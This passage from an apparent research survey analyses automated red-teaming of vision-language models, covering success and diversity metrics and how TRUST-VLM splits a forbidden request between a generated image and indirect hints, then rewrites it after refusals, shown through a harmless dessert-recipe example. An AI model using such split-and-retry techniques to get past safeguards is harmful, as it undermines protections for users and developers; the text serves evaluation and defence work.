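None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of changing the text, the effect of changing the image, and whatever extra comes from changing both. A tester could do so by running the same goals under four conditions, with the text altered or not, crossed with the image altered or not. Here are some invented results for the conjuring rule:

| | Neutral image | Altered image |
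|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0% | 10% |
| Altered question | 20% | 60% |

If the two changes worked independently, the pair would fail only when both changes failed. That would happen in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, so the expected success rate is 28%. A result near 28% would mean that the joint method only combines two separate weaknesses. The invented result of 60% is much higher, which indicates an interaction: each change makes the other more effective.

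Real models sometimes fail on the plain question too. If b is the success rate with neither change, t with only the text altered and i with only the image altered, the expected rate for both is

1 − (1 − t)(1 − i) ÷ (1 − b)

With b at 5% in the example, the expected rate drops from 28% to about 24%. The formula assumes that the two changes succeed independently. If both tend to succeed on the same easy goals, the expected rate is even lower, so the tester should also count the goals that are achieved only when both parts change.

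The neutral condition should include some picture, because even a blank attachment can change how often a model refuses.

All four conditions also need the same number of attempts. A text-only method with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in four attempts 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example. If the tester lets a joint method retry after failures but gives a single-modality method only one attempt, the effect of the retries can easily look like an interaction between image and text.

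When the image and the text are each harmless alone, an interaction between them shows only that the request needs both parts, even if the test is run properly. A question about where "it" has gone, sent with a neutral picture, doesn't ask for a secret, so the design nearly guarantees that changing only the image or only the text will score close to zero. To find out whether splitting the request also makes the model less likely to refuse, the tester needs a text-only equivalent like those in MSTS.

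Zhang and colleagues come closest to the crossed test. When they switched off MM-Plan's image operations, its success rate fell by 27.5% on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 18.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B. These appear to be percentage points. If so, changing only the conversation succeeded about 19% of the time on Claude, compared with 46% for changing both and 8% for a direct request. They give no figure for changing only the image. By the formula above, changing only the image would have to succeed about 39% of the time to explain the result without an interaction, which seems high for cropping and blurring. This is reasonable evidence of a joint effect, but only for one method and for images that the answer depends on.

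The main text of TRUST-VLM reports no experiment that holds the image or the text fixed while changing the other, so its success rates cannot show how much the pairing contributes. Chen and colleagues choose one activity and write both the image caption and the text for it, citing earlier findings that VLMs are more vulnerable to attacks that use both image and text. Their experiments vary the number of examples, hints and retries, and the threshold for using feedback.

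## Why are success rate and diversity both goals, and how are they measured?

A tester wants test cases that are both successful and varied, and needs a way to measure each. A success rate of 100% can come from a thousand test cases that all exploit one flaw. If the test cases are varied but the model declines them all, they have revealed no flaw, and they don't show that the model is safe unless they were hard tests.

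Some direct evidence suggests that a high success rate alone can be of little use. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied text-only agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) and attacks that hide instructions in the documents an agent reads. They ran two automated red-teaming methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B. They then trained the model separately to resist each method's attacks and tested it against new ones. PISmith had succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on only 33%, but the model trained on PISmith's attacks was weaker. The strongest new attack succeeded against it on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's attacks. In the three other comparisons the gap was only one or two tasks out of 40, so the evidence rests mostly on this one result. He, Wang and colleagues think PISmith was reusing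 a few strategies on more tasks.

### Why optimising for success narrows the search

In Perez and colleagues' experiments, the attacker models with the highest success rates asked the most repetitive questions. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, explain why this happens. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning typically receives the reward

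R(y) − β · KL

R(y) is the judge's score for the target model's answer y, and β · KL penalizes the attacker model for drifting from its starting point, as a similar penalty did in Perez and colleagues' work. Once the attacker model finds a few questions that work, training makes those questions more likely. Repeating one gets as much reward as finding a new one, so the attacker model gradually moves towards asking the same question every time.

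A larger β restores variety, as it did for Perez and colleagues, but lowers the success rate because the starting model is worse at red-teaming. None of the values that Hong and colleagues tried gave both high variety and a high success rate. They also raised the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, from 0.7 to 2.0. This increased variety, but by much less than their own method did.

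That method adds a reward for novelty, an idea they took from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning:

R(y) − β · KL − λ₀ · log π(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)

Here π(x) is the probability that the attacker model gives to its own question x, so the term with λ₀ rewards unlikely questions. B₁ is higher when x differs more in wording from the questions generated so far, and B₂ is higher when it differs more in meaning. Repeating a question lowers both, so the attacker model gets a higher reward for trying new ones. The λ₀ term does not compare x with earlier questions. When Hong and colleagues added only that term, variety in wording did not change. Adding only the wording reward improved variety in both wording and meaning.

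The attacker model was GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters. When the target model had to continue film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker succeeded about as often as the ordinary one and produced more varied test cases. Against two instruction-following models, it also succeeded more often, perhaps because successful questions were harder to find and a wider search helped.

It also found 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had an official toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. I would not read much into the 196, because the paper's examples are odd questions with odd but polite answers.

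The classifier assigns a 94% probability of toxicity to one answer that tells the user they cannot become a doctor because they are a language model. A novelty reward encourages finding new kinds of classifier mistakes like this one just as much as new flaws in the model being tested.

### What the success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is a simple fraction:

ASR = goals for which the judge finds a harmful answer ÷ all goals tested

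Suppose a tester tries to get a model to reveal the secrets of ten conjuring tricks and succeeds with seven. The attack success rate (ASR) per trick is 70%. If the tester made 40 attempts in total and seven succeeded, the ASR per attempt is 17.5%. A paper needs to state which rate it reports.

What a success rate measures also depends on who chooses the goals. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) presents a method that searches for new strategies for attacking VLMs, and tests it on 500 fixed questions from the SafeBench benchmark. Chen and colleagues instead let the attacker model pick a harmful activity in each round, and count the share of rounds that succeed. They instruct the model to come up with new ideas each time, but the success rate doesn't depend on whether it does. Their 95% success rate on LLaVA-1.5 therefore covers only the activities the attacker model chose, which may not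 represent the whole harm category.

### Variety in wording

Most papers measure variety in text with BLEU, a score that researchers first developed for grading machine translation. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in a sentence also occur in a set of reference sentences. Self-BLEU uses the other test cases as the references. The tester computes it for each test case and takes the average:

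Text diversity = 1 − average Self-BLEU

A score near 0 means that the test cases share almost all their wording, and 1 means that they share none. Take three questions:

- A: How does the coin vanish from the hand?
- B: How does the card vanish from the hand?
- C: Which sleeve is the magician using?

This example counts only two-word sequences to keep the arithmetic short. A has seven, and five of them also appear in B, so A scores 5/7, or about 0.71. B scores the same, and C scores 0. The average is 0.48, so the diversity is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

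If we replace B with "What makes a coin disappear out of his palm?", no two questions share a two-word sequence any more, so the diversity score rises to 1. But the new question asks for the same secret as A, while the old one asked about a different trick, so the set covers less even though it scores higher.

The full BLEU score combines sequences of several lengths and penalises sentences that are too short. Hong and colleagues average the results for sequences of two to five words. Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of test cases, because a larger set is more likely to contain any given sequence. Hong and colleagues correct for this by averaging the scores of 100 random subsets of 100 test cases each. Text length also affects Self-BLEU, so *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds measures that depend less on length. These are based on how many different word sequences the whole collection contains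 and how evenly they occur.

Diversity scores also depend on which part of the text the tester measures. Chen and colleagues' method puts two short hints into a fixed template, and their text diversity score of 0.88 seems to cover only the hints. Including the template would lower it. Li and colleagues copy this 0.88 into a table where four other methods score 0 because their text never changes. Leaving out the template is reasonable because the hints carry the part of the request that varies, but the table exaggerates the difference between the methods.

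### Variety in pictures

For images, both papers use CLIP, a pair of neural networks that convert pictures and text into vectors. Its developers trained it so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The diversity score averages it over all pairs of pictures:

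Image diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity

Suppose a set has two pictures of a hand holding a coin and one of a stage cabinet. The two hand pictures have a similarity of 0.9, and the cabinet picture has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 with them. The average is 0.6, so the diversity is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

An average can hide a lot of repetition. For example, a set of ten pictures might contain five nearly identical hands and five nearly identical cabinets, with a similarity of 0.95 between pictures of the same thing and 0.3 between a hand and a cabinet. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are of the same thing and 25 are mixed, so the average similarity is 0.59 and the diversity, which is one minus that average, is 0.41. Ten pictures of ten different tricks, with a similarity of 0.6 for every pair, would score slightly lower, at 0.40. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about text, that a few very dissimilar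 test cases can be diverse and still miss most of the inputs that work.

A low diversity score can also be misleading. FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request into the picture, scores only 0.075 for image diversity and 0 for text diversity in Li and colleagues' results. Its requests differ from picture to picture, but pictures of writing probably all get similar CLIP vectors.

### Variety in strategy

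Two questions about a coin trick can share no words and still both rely on the claim that the magician has given permission. A developer can address both by teaching the model to ignore that claim. Comparing the full text of the questions misses this shared claim, partly because, as He and colleagues point out, details such as names and account numbers dominate the comparison.

Li and colleagues therefore measure the strategies separately from the test cases. They join each strategy's name to the prompt generated for it, convert the result into a CLIP vector, and compute two scores:

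- Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far each strategy is from the k strategies most similar to it.
- Nearest-neighbour entropy measures how evenly the strategies are spread out.

*RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, explains a similar entropy score. The distance from a test case to its kth nearest neighbour shows how crowded the region around it is. The entropy is the average negative logarithm of this crowding, and it is highest when the test cases are evenly spread.

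Three strategies at points 0, 0.1 and 0.9 on a line have nearest-neighbour distances (k = 1) of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which average 0.33. Three evenly spaced points, at 0, 0.33 and 0.67, have the same average. Entropy distinguishes the two sets because it uses logarithms, which penalise small distances heavily. Leaving out constants, the average logarithm is −1.61 for the uneven set and −1.10 for the even one.

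The choice of k can reverse this ranking. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues set k to one less than the number of strategies, so every other strategy counts as a neighbour. In the example, k becomes 2, and the average distance to both neighbours is 0.60 for the uneven set and 0.44 for the even one. The set with two nearly identical strategies now scores higher, because a near-copy lowers the score very little when k is this large. The ranking is the same if the score uses only the distance to the kth neighbour.

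Li and colleagues compared 15 strategies that their method, TreeTeaming, found against GPT-4o with 15 taken from published methods. The TreeTeaming set scored slightly higher on distance (0.275 against 0.263) and entropy (2.705 against 2.694). With only five strategies from each set, it scored lower on distance. The entropy scores are very close to the natural logarithm of the number of strategies (2.708 for 15), which suggests that they mostly reflect how many strategies there are. The claim that TreeTeaming found a more diverse set than all the earlier methods combined therefore rests on small differences. The gap was larger when Li and colleagues stored the strategies in a plain list instead of a tree that groups related ones. Entropy against GPT-4o fell to 2.538, and the success rate fell from 87.6% to 71.8%.

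He and colleagues instead measure how much of a new attack the known strategies already explain. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out its subject. A program reduces thousands of these descriptions to a short list of recurring components. Another language model then rates how fully these components explain a new attack, and the rating is converted to a 0 to 1 scale to give what they call the explainability score.

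He and colleagues used the score to check whether RL-Hammer and PISmith kept learning new strategies. If the methods did, components from each one's attacks should have explained a separate set of unseen attacks increasingly well. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off early at about 0.20, although the method kept finding successful attacks. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two measurements. He and colleagues' method, which rewards attacks that the known components don't explain, reached about 0.60. Although the score depends on language models to name and compare strategies, and they tested it only on text, it comes closer than Self-BLEU to measuring what a developer wants to know.

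Testers can also measure diversity in the target model's behavior. *SIRAJ* (2025), another method for testing agents, counts the different sequences of tool calls that its test cases produce. Showing the attacker model its earlier test cases raised the average count from 18.3 to 28.4. The equivalent for a VLM would be to count different kinds of harmful answer, but a high count wouldn't show that the questions were varied. Hong and colleagues compared their method with one that rewarded varied answers, and its attacker model got them by asking nearly the same question repeatedly.

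### Is the test case on topic, and is it harmful in itself?

Chen and colleagues report two further measures. One is alignment, which is how closely a test case matches the activity that the attacker model chose for it. They compute the cosine similarity between the activity and the text prompt using vectors from the language model BERT, and between the activity and the picture using vectors from CLIP. In the conjuring example, a picture of a rabbit in a test about a vanishing coin should score low.

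Chen and colleagues' method had alignment scores of 0.76 for text and 0.26 for images. The two scores come from different models, so they don't show that the pictures fit worse. CLIP similarities between a picture and even a good caption are usually well below 1. The higher text score of the two benchmarks they compared it with was 0.39, but those benchmarks don't define specific activities, so Chen and colleagues used the broad harm category instead. They say this makes the comparison harder for their own method, but it could just as easily favor their method, since a prompt written for one activity may well resemble a description of that activity more than a word like "violence". Alignment also compares the picture and the text with the activity separately, so a high score doesn't show that the test case needs both.

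Input toxicity is the share of test cases that look harmful before the target model answers. Chen and colleagues prefer a low value because most users send harmless inputs and a filter would catch openly harmful ones. They run four detectors on the text and six on the image, and count an input as toxic if any detector flags it. Their method's rates were 11.67% for text and 51.00% for images. HADES, an attack that optimises the image and text together, had rates of 83% and 99%.

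Because one flag is enough, the rate depends on the number of detectors. If each detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless inputs, independently of the others, four detectors would flag 19% of them and six would flag 26%. Li and colleagues use one detector for text and one for images, so their lower rates (6.63% and 9.86%) are not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues'.

Chen and colleagues also report how these measures change when they give the attacker model one example instead of eight, or put one hint in the prompt instead of two:

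| Setting | Success rate | Text diversity | Image diversity | Toxic text | Toxic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples, two hints | 95% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 11.67% | 51% |
| One example | 97% | 0.71 | 0.39 | 19% | 60% |
| One hint | 96% | 0.73 | 0.36 | 22% | 59% |

With a few hundred test cases, a difference of one or two percentage points in success rate could easily be chance, while the loss of diversity is large. On this model, the extra examples and the second hint seem to add variety with almost no loss of success. The paper describes this as a trade-off between success and variety. A model that is harder to attack might show a real trade-off, which is hard to detect when every setting succeeds at least 95% of the time.

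### Can a diversity score rise without finding new flaws?

A diversity score can include test cases that failed. Hong and colleagues exclude these by measuring diversity only among test cases whose answers exceed a chosen toxicity threshold. DiveR-CT compares methods at set success rates, and treats a method with a much lower rate as not comparable. Chen and colleagues don't specify which test cases they count. This hardly affects the score for their own method, because nearly all its test cases succeed. But RTVLM, a benchmark in the same comparison, has the highest image diversity (0.52) and succeeds only 24% of the time, so its successful images could be much less varied than the whole set.

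Meaningless changes can raise the diversity score too. RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker model earned its diversity reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same strategy, according to He and colleagues. Hong and colleagues added a penalty for gibberish when testing models that follow instructions. The penalty kept most of the questions readable, but a readable question can still be a rewording of an earlier one. Measures of image diversity probably have the same problem. TreeTeaming's tools can rotate, blur or recolour an image, and some of its image diversity of 0.641 may come from such edits.

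How a method combines the two goals affects how much this matters. Hong and colleagues add the novelty reward to the success reward, so a new question can earn something even if it fails. If the weight on novelty is too high, the attacker model can do well by being merely unusual. He and colleagues multiply the two:

strategy reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

The success term is either 1 or 0, so a failed attack scores zero on it however new the attack is. *AutoRISE* (2026), which has an AI agent rewrite the code of its attack strategies, combines success, variety in meaning, novelty and coverage into a single score. This helps a program decide whether to keep a change, but a reader can't tell from the score whether a method found many flaws or repeated a few. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) aims for Pareto optimality, where no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse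 on the other. It generates many test cases in parallel, even though each may be less likely to succeed. Reporting the two goals separately lets the developer choose between them.

None of these scores directly measures the number of flaws. A developer could get closer to a count by fixing one weakness and rerunning all the successful test cases. If training the model on one picture of a closed hand stops 900 of 1,000 cases from succeeding, those 900 probably relied on much the same flaw, whatever their diversity score was.

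## How does an attacker model write an image and text pair from examples?

In Chen and colleagues' TRUST-VLM, the attacker model writes the material for each test case as a single text containing a subject, a caption for the picture, and two short hints for the text prompt. It learns the format from eight finished examples. Perez and colleagues' few-shot method and FLIRT both filled the attacker model's prompt with questions that had already worked. TRUST-VLM instead keeps the same eight examples for a harm category throughout the test, so poorly chosen examples are not replaced.

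### From a category to a finished pair

The attacker model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, receives general instructions and the eight examples for one harm category. Each example names the category and a specific activity within it, then gives a caption and two hints. ChatGPT wrote the examples.

As in the conjuring example, the attacker model chooses a specific activity and writes a caption for a picture of it. For the text prompt, it writes only the two hints, which are short sentences that describe the activity indirectly. The program then inserts the hints into a fixed template.

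The text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, receives only the caption, and the target model receives only the picture and the text prompt. Neither is given the name of the activity, so the target model has to infer it by combining the picture with the hints.

The attacker model's sampling settings also encourage variety. Its temperature is 3.0, whereas 1.0 would leave the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before drawing the next token, so at T = 3 a token that was eight times as likely as another becomes only twice as likely. The program draws from at most the 50 most likely tokens, which stops the text from turning into nonsense.

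### A harmless example: the kitchen assistant

Suppose a company builds a kitchen assistant on a VLM. Users send it photographs of food and ask for help, and its only rule is not to give dessert recipes. The tester writes eight examples for the category "desserts" and asks the attacker model for a new test case. The table shows one of the eight examples, the new output, and what the program does with each part.

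| Part | One of the eight examples | New output | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Desserts | Desserts (the tester supplies this) | Stays with the tester |
| Activity | Making chocolate mousse | Making apple crumble | Stays with the tester |
| Caption | Small glasses of chocolate mousse on a café table | A baking dish of apple crumble on a kitchen counter, next to a pile of apple peel | Goes to the text-to-image model |
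| First hint | It has to chill before anyone eats it | The fruit goes in before the topping | Goes into the template |
| Second hint | Much of its volume is air | People usually eat it warm | Goes into the template |

In this example, the template is a fixed question about the dish in the picture, with space for two hints. The text-to-image model draws the baking dish and the program fills in the template, which completes the pair. The text never mentions apples, crumble or dessert, and the picture contains no request.

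### Why the activity comes first

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the activity a comes first, then the caption c and the hints h, the probability of the whole output is

P(a, c, h) = P(a) × P(c | a) × P(h | a, c)

The caption depends on the activity, and the hints depend on both the activity and the caption, so the attacker model is likely to stay on one subject. Every term also depends on the category and the examples.

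The alternative is to write the caption and the hints separately, knowing only that the category is desserts. If each writer picked one of 20 desserts at random, they would choose the same one only 5% of the time. The other pairs would be mismatched, such as a picture of a crumble with hints about ice cream.

Chen and colleagues say that the attacker model chooses the activity first, and the examples in their prompt follow that order, but the prompt's written instructions put the activity last, after the caption and the hints. The model is also instructed to follow the structure of the examples, so the activity probably does come first in practice. If it came last, it would only describe a pair that the model had already written.

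Chen and colleagues credit this step for the close match between their test cases and the chosen activities. That is plausible, but no experiment in their main text removes the activity from the prompt. The match barely changes when they vary other parts of the prompt. Text alignment is 0.76 by default, 0.75 with one example and 0.73 with one hint, and image alignment stays at 0.26 or 0.27. These results suggest that keeping the pair on one subject doesn't depend much on the number of examples or the second hint.

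Planning before writing can also increase variety. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) compares direct answers with answers that follow an outline. In a task that asked for a popular name, 20 direct answers contained only 2 distinct names, while 20 answers written from outlines contained 18 to 20. But outlines can add variety only if they differ from one another. If the kitchen tester's attacker model planned for apple crumble in every round, the image and text in each pair would match perfectly, but the pairs would vary very little.

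### What changes with fewer examples or hints

In Chen and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, cutting the examples from eight to one, or the hints from two to one, made the test cases less varied and more likely to look toxic. The success rate stayed between 95% and 97%.

The differences in success rate are too small to interpret. If Chen and colleagues generated 200 test cases for this model, as they say, there were 10 failures with eight examples and 6 with one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for error bars makes small evaluations look more precise than they are, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 91.0% to 97.3% with eight examples and 93.6% to 98.6% with one, so the two overlap heavily. If the true success rate were 96% in both settings, a gap of at least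 four failures would appear in about a third of such comparisons. A tester would need around 1,500 cases per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 95% and 97%.

The number of cases is uncertain. Six categories with 50 rounds each make 300 cases. With eight examples, 11.67% of text prompts were flagged as toxic, which is 35 out of 300 but can't be a whole number out of 200. Using 300 doesn't change the conclusion about success, but it does make the rise in toxic text look real. A rise from 35 flagged prompts with eight examples to 57 with one would be unlikely if the two settings were equally toxic.

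The same paper reports a 99% success rate for TRUST-VLM when comparing it with HADES, with the same diversity and alignment scores as in the 95% result. If both figures describe the same setup, this 4-point gap is larger than the difference in success rate between using one example and using eight.

Even with a larger sample, the comparison could mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. In TRUST-VLM the attacker model chooses the activities, and changing the examples can change its choices. With only the mousse example, the kitchen tester's attacker model might choose only chilled desserts, which the assistant might explain more readily than baked ones. The success rate would then rise even though the test cases were no better.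 The tester could avoid this by fixing a list of desserts in advance and changing only the examples.

The success rates also count test cases that worked only after the attacker model had rewritten them, so a weak first draft can score the same as a strong one. The success rate on first attempts would show the effect of the examples more clearly.

The changes in diversity are larger, but Chen and colleagues report only one score per setting, with no error bars. In the one-example setting, the result may also depend on which example they kept. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) handles this better in a similar experiment on generated test data, drawing a new combination from 16 examples for each run and repeating each setting five times.

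Image diversity fell sharply when Chen and colleagues removed one hint, which is puzzling because the examples put the caption before the hints, and a hint that the model hasn't written yet can't affect the caption. The shorter examples may have changed the captions, or the model may have changed them when rewriting failed test cases. Image diversity may also vary a lot from run to run, in which case the drop with one example deserves less weight too. Part of the drop in text diversity may come from length, since Self-BLEU is sensitive to length and one hint is shorter than two.

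Even a real rise in text diversity might be mostly a change of wording. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) examines how language models write school exercises and feedback. Asking two recent models for more diversity reduced their average Self-BLEU by 33.6% but hardly changed the kinds of task they wrote. The same could happen in the kitchen tester's case if the attacker model described crumble in new words. Counting distinct desserts would reveal this, and Chen and colleagues could count distinct activities.

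Despite these doubts, the results are a reason to use eight examples. GPT-4o would be a better model than LLaVA-1.5 for testing whether the extra variety lowers the success rate. TRUST-VLM succeeded on GPT-4o 82% of the time, which leaves more room for the rate to rise or fall.

### How the examples limit the search

The attacker model can choose activities that the examples don't mention, but the examples influence its choices. Four of the eight examples for violence involve unrest or crime in a public place, so that prompt steers the model towards such scenes. ChatGPT wrote Chen and colleagues' examples, so any part of a category that it left out can also be missing from the test.

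To counter this, the prompt instructs the attacker model to bring in new ideas and avoid repeating itself. That may not help much. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of how varied language models' answers are, finds that instructing models to give novel answers is only marginally effective.

A more structured prompt may work better than a longer list of examples. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, the number of examples had little effect on data quality when the model was guided by a schema, which describes the cases required. For desserts, a schema might require a mix of baked, frozen, fried and raw dishes. Coverage would then depend on this list, which a person can check more easily than a language model's tendencies.

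Li and colleagues also object that TRUST-VLM only varies test cases within one strategy that people designed in advance. The template supports their point, since every test case asks the target model to interpret a picture with the help of hints. More examples can add content such as desserts, but they can't change the kind of test. TreeTeaming starts from a single example and still had a text diversity of 0.83, so a method can produce varied test cases without many examples if another part of it broadens the search.

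### When the attacker model refuses

Llama 3.1 has had its own safety training and sometimes refuses to write the hints or the caption. Chen and colleagues say these refusals slightly increase the processing time. The delay may be longer for some categories than for others. Writing the text for a successful test case took 139 seconds on average for self-harm, compared with 45 to 67 seconds for the other five categories. Making the image took about six seconds and was no slower than average for self-harm. Repeated refusals would produce this pattern, although the paper doesn't give the cause.

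Refusals can also bias the test. If the attacker model refuses to write pairs about some activities more often than others, the finished set will contain fewer of those pairs, and the success rate will be a poor measure of how the target model handles those activities. Reporting how often the attacker model refused each activity would let a developer see which activities are underrepresented.

### How the image generator limits variety

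Chen and colleagues suspect that RTVLM scored slightly higher on image diversity because some of its pictures came from websites. They expect that a more advanced text-to-image model would improve their own score.

Research on image generators gives some reason to doubt this. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measured variety in 12 of them. Their method asks for pictures of an object without specifying some attribute, such as the shape of a cake. A VLM then identifies the shape in each picture, and the score is

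diversity = entropy of the observed shapes ÷ log₂(number of possible shapes)

A score of 1 means every shape is equally common, and 0 means the generator always draws the same one. With four possible shapes, a set of nine round cakes and one square cake has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives a score of 0.23.

The two-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.47, tied for the lowest of the 12. The model in TRUST-VLM is the same size, according to Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*. The original Stable Diffusion scored 0.64. Larger models tended to produce less variety, as did models that followed their captions more closely. Rassin and colleagues caution that comparing 12 models with different designs and training data can't establish that size is the cause. Still, a more advanced generator could easily produce better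 but less varied pictures.

TreeTeaming's higher image diversity doesn't settle the question, because it combined a newer generator with edited pictures and many more strategies.

Changing the captions is a more direct way to increase variety. *DIMCIM* (2025) tested a generator that drew refrigerators in few colours when the caption named no colour, but drew other colours when the caption asked for them. The same approach should work for cakes. "A cake on a table" will usually produce a round one, while "a square cake in a tin" specifies the shape. When Chen and colleagues added seven examples, image diversity rose with the same generator, which suggests that the captions had been partly limiting it. For a red team, though, images of ten different desserts are probably more useful than images of one cake in ten shapes.

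A generator can also leave out the subject. When Rassin and colleagues checked 1,000 pictures from the 12 generators, 92 didn't show the object in the caption. Some of their captions put objects in deliberately odd places, such as a cookie in a volcano's crater, so generators may leave out the object less often when captions are ordinary. If the crumble is missing from the picture, the kitchen assistant may fail to answer because it can't tell what the dish is, and the tester could wrongly conclude that it obeyed the rule. TreeTeaming checks for this kind of problem by having a small VLM decide whether each pair carries out the intended strategy. TRUST-VLM's generation step has no such check and sends the pair to the target model as soon as the picture is ready.

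## How is the target model's answer used to repair a failed test?

When a test case fails, TRUST-VLM sorts the target model's answer into stored types and gives the attacker model human-written advice for each type. The attacker model then rewrites the caption and the hints, and the program tries again, up to 50 times for one activity. The success rate rises steeply over the first few rewrites. It would also rise if the attacker model kept trying without advice, and Chen and colleagues report no experiment that separates the effect of the advice from the effect of repeated attempts.

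### Judging the answer

If either judge, Llama Guard 2 or MD-Judge, labels the answer harmful, the round ends in success. Otherwise, the program keeps MD-Judge's written analysis, which may point out that the target model refused, gave safety information or answered vaguely.

The open target models always choose the most likely next token, so the same pair always produces the same answer, and the result of a failed test can change only if the pair changes. The models must also write at least 256 tokens. A refusal is usually shorter, so the model has to keep writing after it, and the judges may assess some text that exists only because of this minimum.

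### Classification by entailment

The program then uses BART-Large-MNLI to work out how the test failed. This language model was trained on pairs of sentences called a premise and a hypothesis. People had labelled each pair as entailment (the premise supports the hypothesis), contradiction, or neutral (neither).

A tester can use an entailment model as a general-purpose classifier by treating the text as the premise and rewriting each label as a hypothesis. If the premise is "I'm sorry, I can't give you that recipe" and the hypothesis is "This text is a refusal", the model should find that the premise entails the hypothesis. The tester can add a label by writing a new hypothesis, without further training.

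The usual score for a label leaves out the neutral option:

score = P(entailment) ÷ (P(entailment) + P(contradiction))

If the model gives 60% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 5% to contradiction, the score is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05) = 0.92. TRUST-VLM accepts a label if its score is above 0.75, which on this formula means entailment is more than three times as likely as contradiction.

The program scores the target model's answer against eight labels, such as refusing or changing the subject. It then scores MD-Judge's analysis against eight others, such as a lack of detail. Several labels can pass at once. On LLaVA-1.5, an average of about two answer labels passed in every harm category. The average for the analysis labels ranged from 5.3 to 6.6 across categories.

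Those high numbers suggest that the analysis labels don't distinguish well between failures. In the violence category, either six or seven of the eight labels passed every time. One of the eight, that the judge rated the answer safe, is true of every failed test. The formula may also contribute to the high numbers, if Chen and colleagues used it. A label with 8% for entailment, 90% for neutral and 2% for contradiction scores 0.80 and passes, although the model rates it as mostly irrelevant to the text.

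### From labels to a new pair

Each of the 16 labels has a stored piece of advice. The advice for answer labels addresses how the target model avoided the request, and the advice for analysis labels addresses what made the answer harmless. The program joins the advice for all the labels that passed and adds it to the attacker model's prompt, along with the failed caption and hints. The attacker model then writes a new caption and hints, and the text-to-image model draws a new picture.

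The activity stays the same throughout. Otherwise the attacker model could drift towards an easier subject, and a success would not be evidence about the activity the round started with.

The attacker model receives the advice but not the answer, so any information it gets about the answer depends on which labels passed. None of the 16 labels concerns the picture, so the advice can't indicate that the target model misread the picture, or that the hints were fine and the picture caused the refusal. This is a limitation for a joint method, because the attacker model has to rewrite both parts without being told which one failed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that more fine-grained feedback could improve the method.

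The advice can't change the strategy either, whereas Li and colleagues' TreeTeaming has a second loop that chooses between strategies.

### The kitchen assistant refuses

The kitchen tester's first pair had a picture of an apple crumble and two hints about it. Suppose the assistant replies that it can't share dessert recipes and explains how to store apples instead. Neither judge finds a recipe. The analysis notes that the assistant followed its rule and gave only general information. The classifier then produces these invented scores, shown for six of the 16 labels:

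| Text | Label | Score | Above 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refuses the request | 0.96 | Yes |
| Answer | Changes the subject | 0.81 | Yes |
| Answer | Replies vaguely | 0.38 | No |
| Analysis | The assistant followed its rule | 0.97 | Yes |
| Analysis | The answer lacks detail | 0.79 | Yes |
| Analysis | The tone is positive | 0.66 | No |

The program looks up the advice for the four labels that passed, and the attacker model rewrites the pair:

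| Part | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Making apple crumble | Making apple crumble |
| Caption | A baking dish of apple crumble on a kitchen counter, next to a pile of apple peel | A spoon breaking the crust of an apple crumble |
| First hint | The fruit goes in before the topping | The top should stay crisp |
| Second hint | People usually eat it warm | Custard goes well with it |

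This time the assistant lists the ingredients and an oven temperature. A judge finds that the answer contains a recipe, and the round succeeds after one refinement.

The assistant may have answered the second version for reasons other than the advice. That version also had a new picture and two new hints, and the assistant might have answered any second version, including one that the attacker model wrote without knowing about the refusal.

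### What Chen and colleagues found

Chen and colleagues varied the maximum number of refinements on LLaVA-1.5 from 0 to 50. In most harm categories, the success rate reached about 90% or more within 10 refinements and then levelled off. Across all target models and categories, successful cases needed fewer than seven refinements on average.

That average covers only the cases that succeeded. If 95 cases succeed after an average of five refinements and the other five fail after all 50, the average over all 100 cases is 7.25 refinements. A developer budgeting for a test needs this higher figure.

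Illegal activity and violence took the fewest refinements, and Chen and colleagues suggest that developers use these counts to find the target model's weakest areas. But the counts also depend on the attacker model. If its eight examples suit violence better than self-harm, violence will take fewer refinements even when the target model is equally weak in both.

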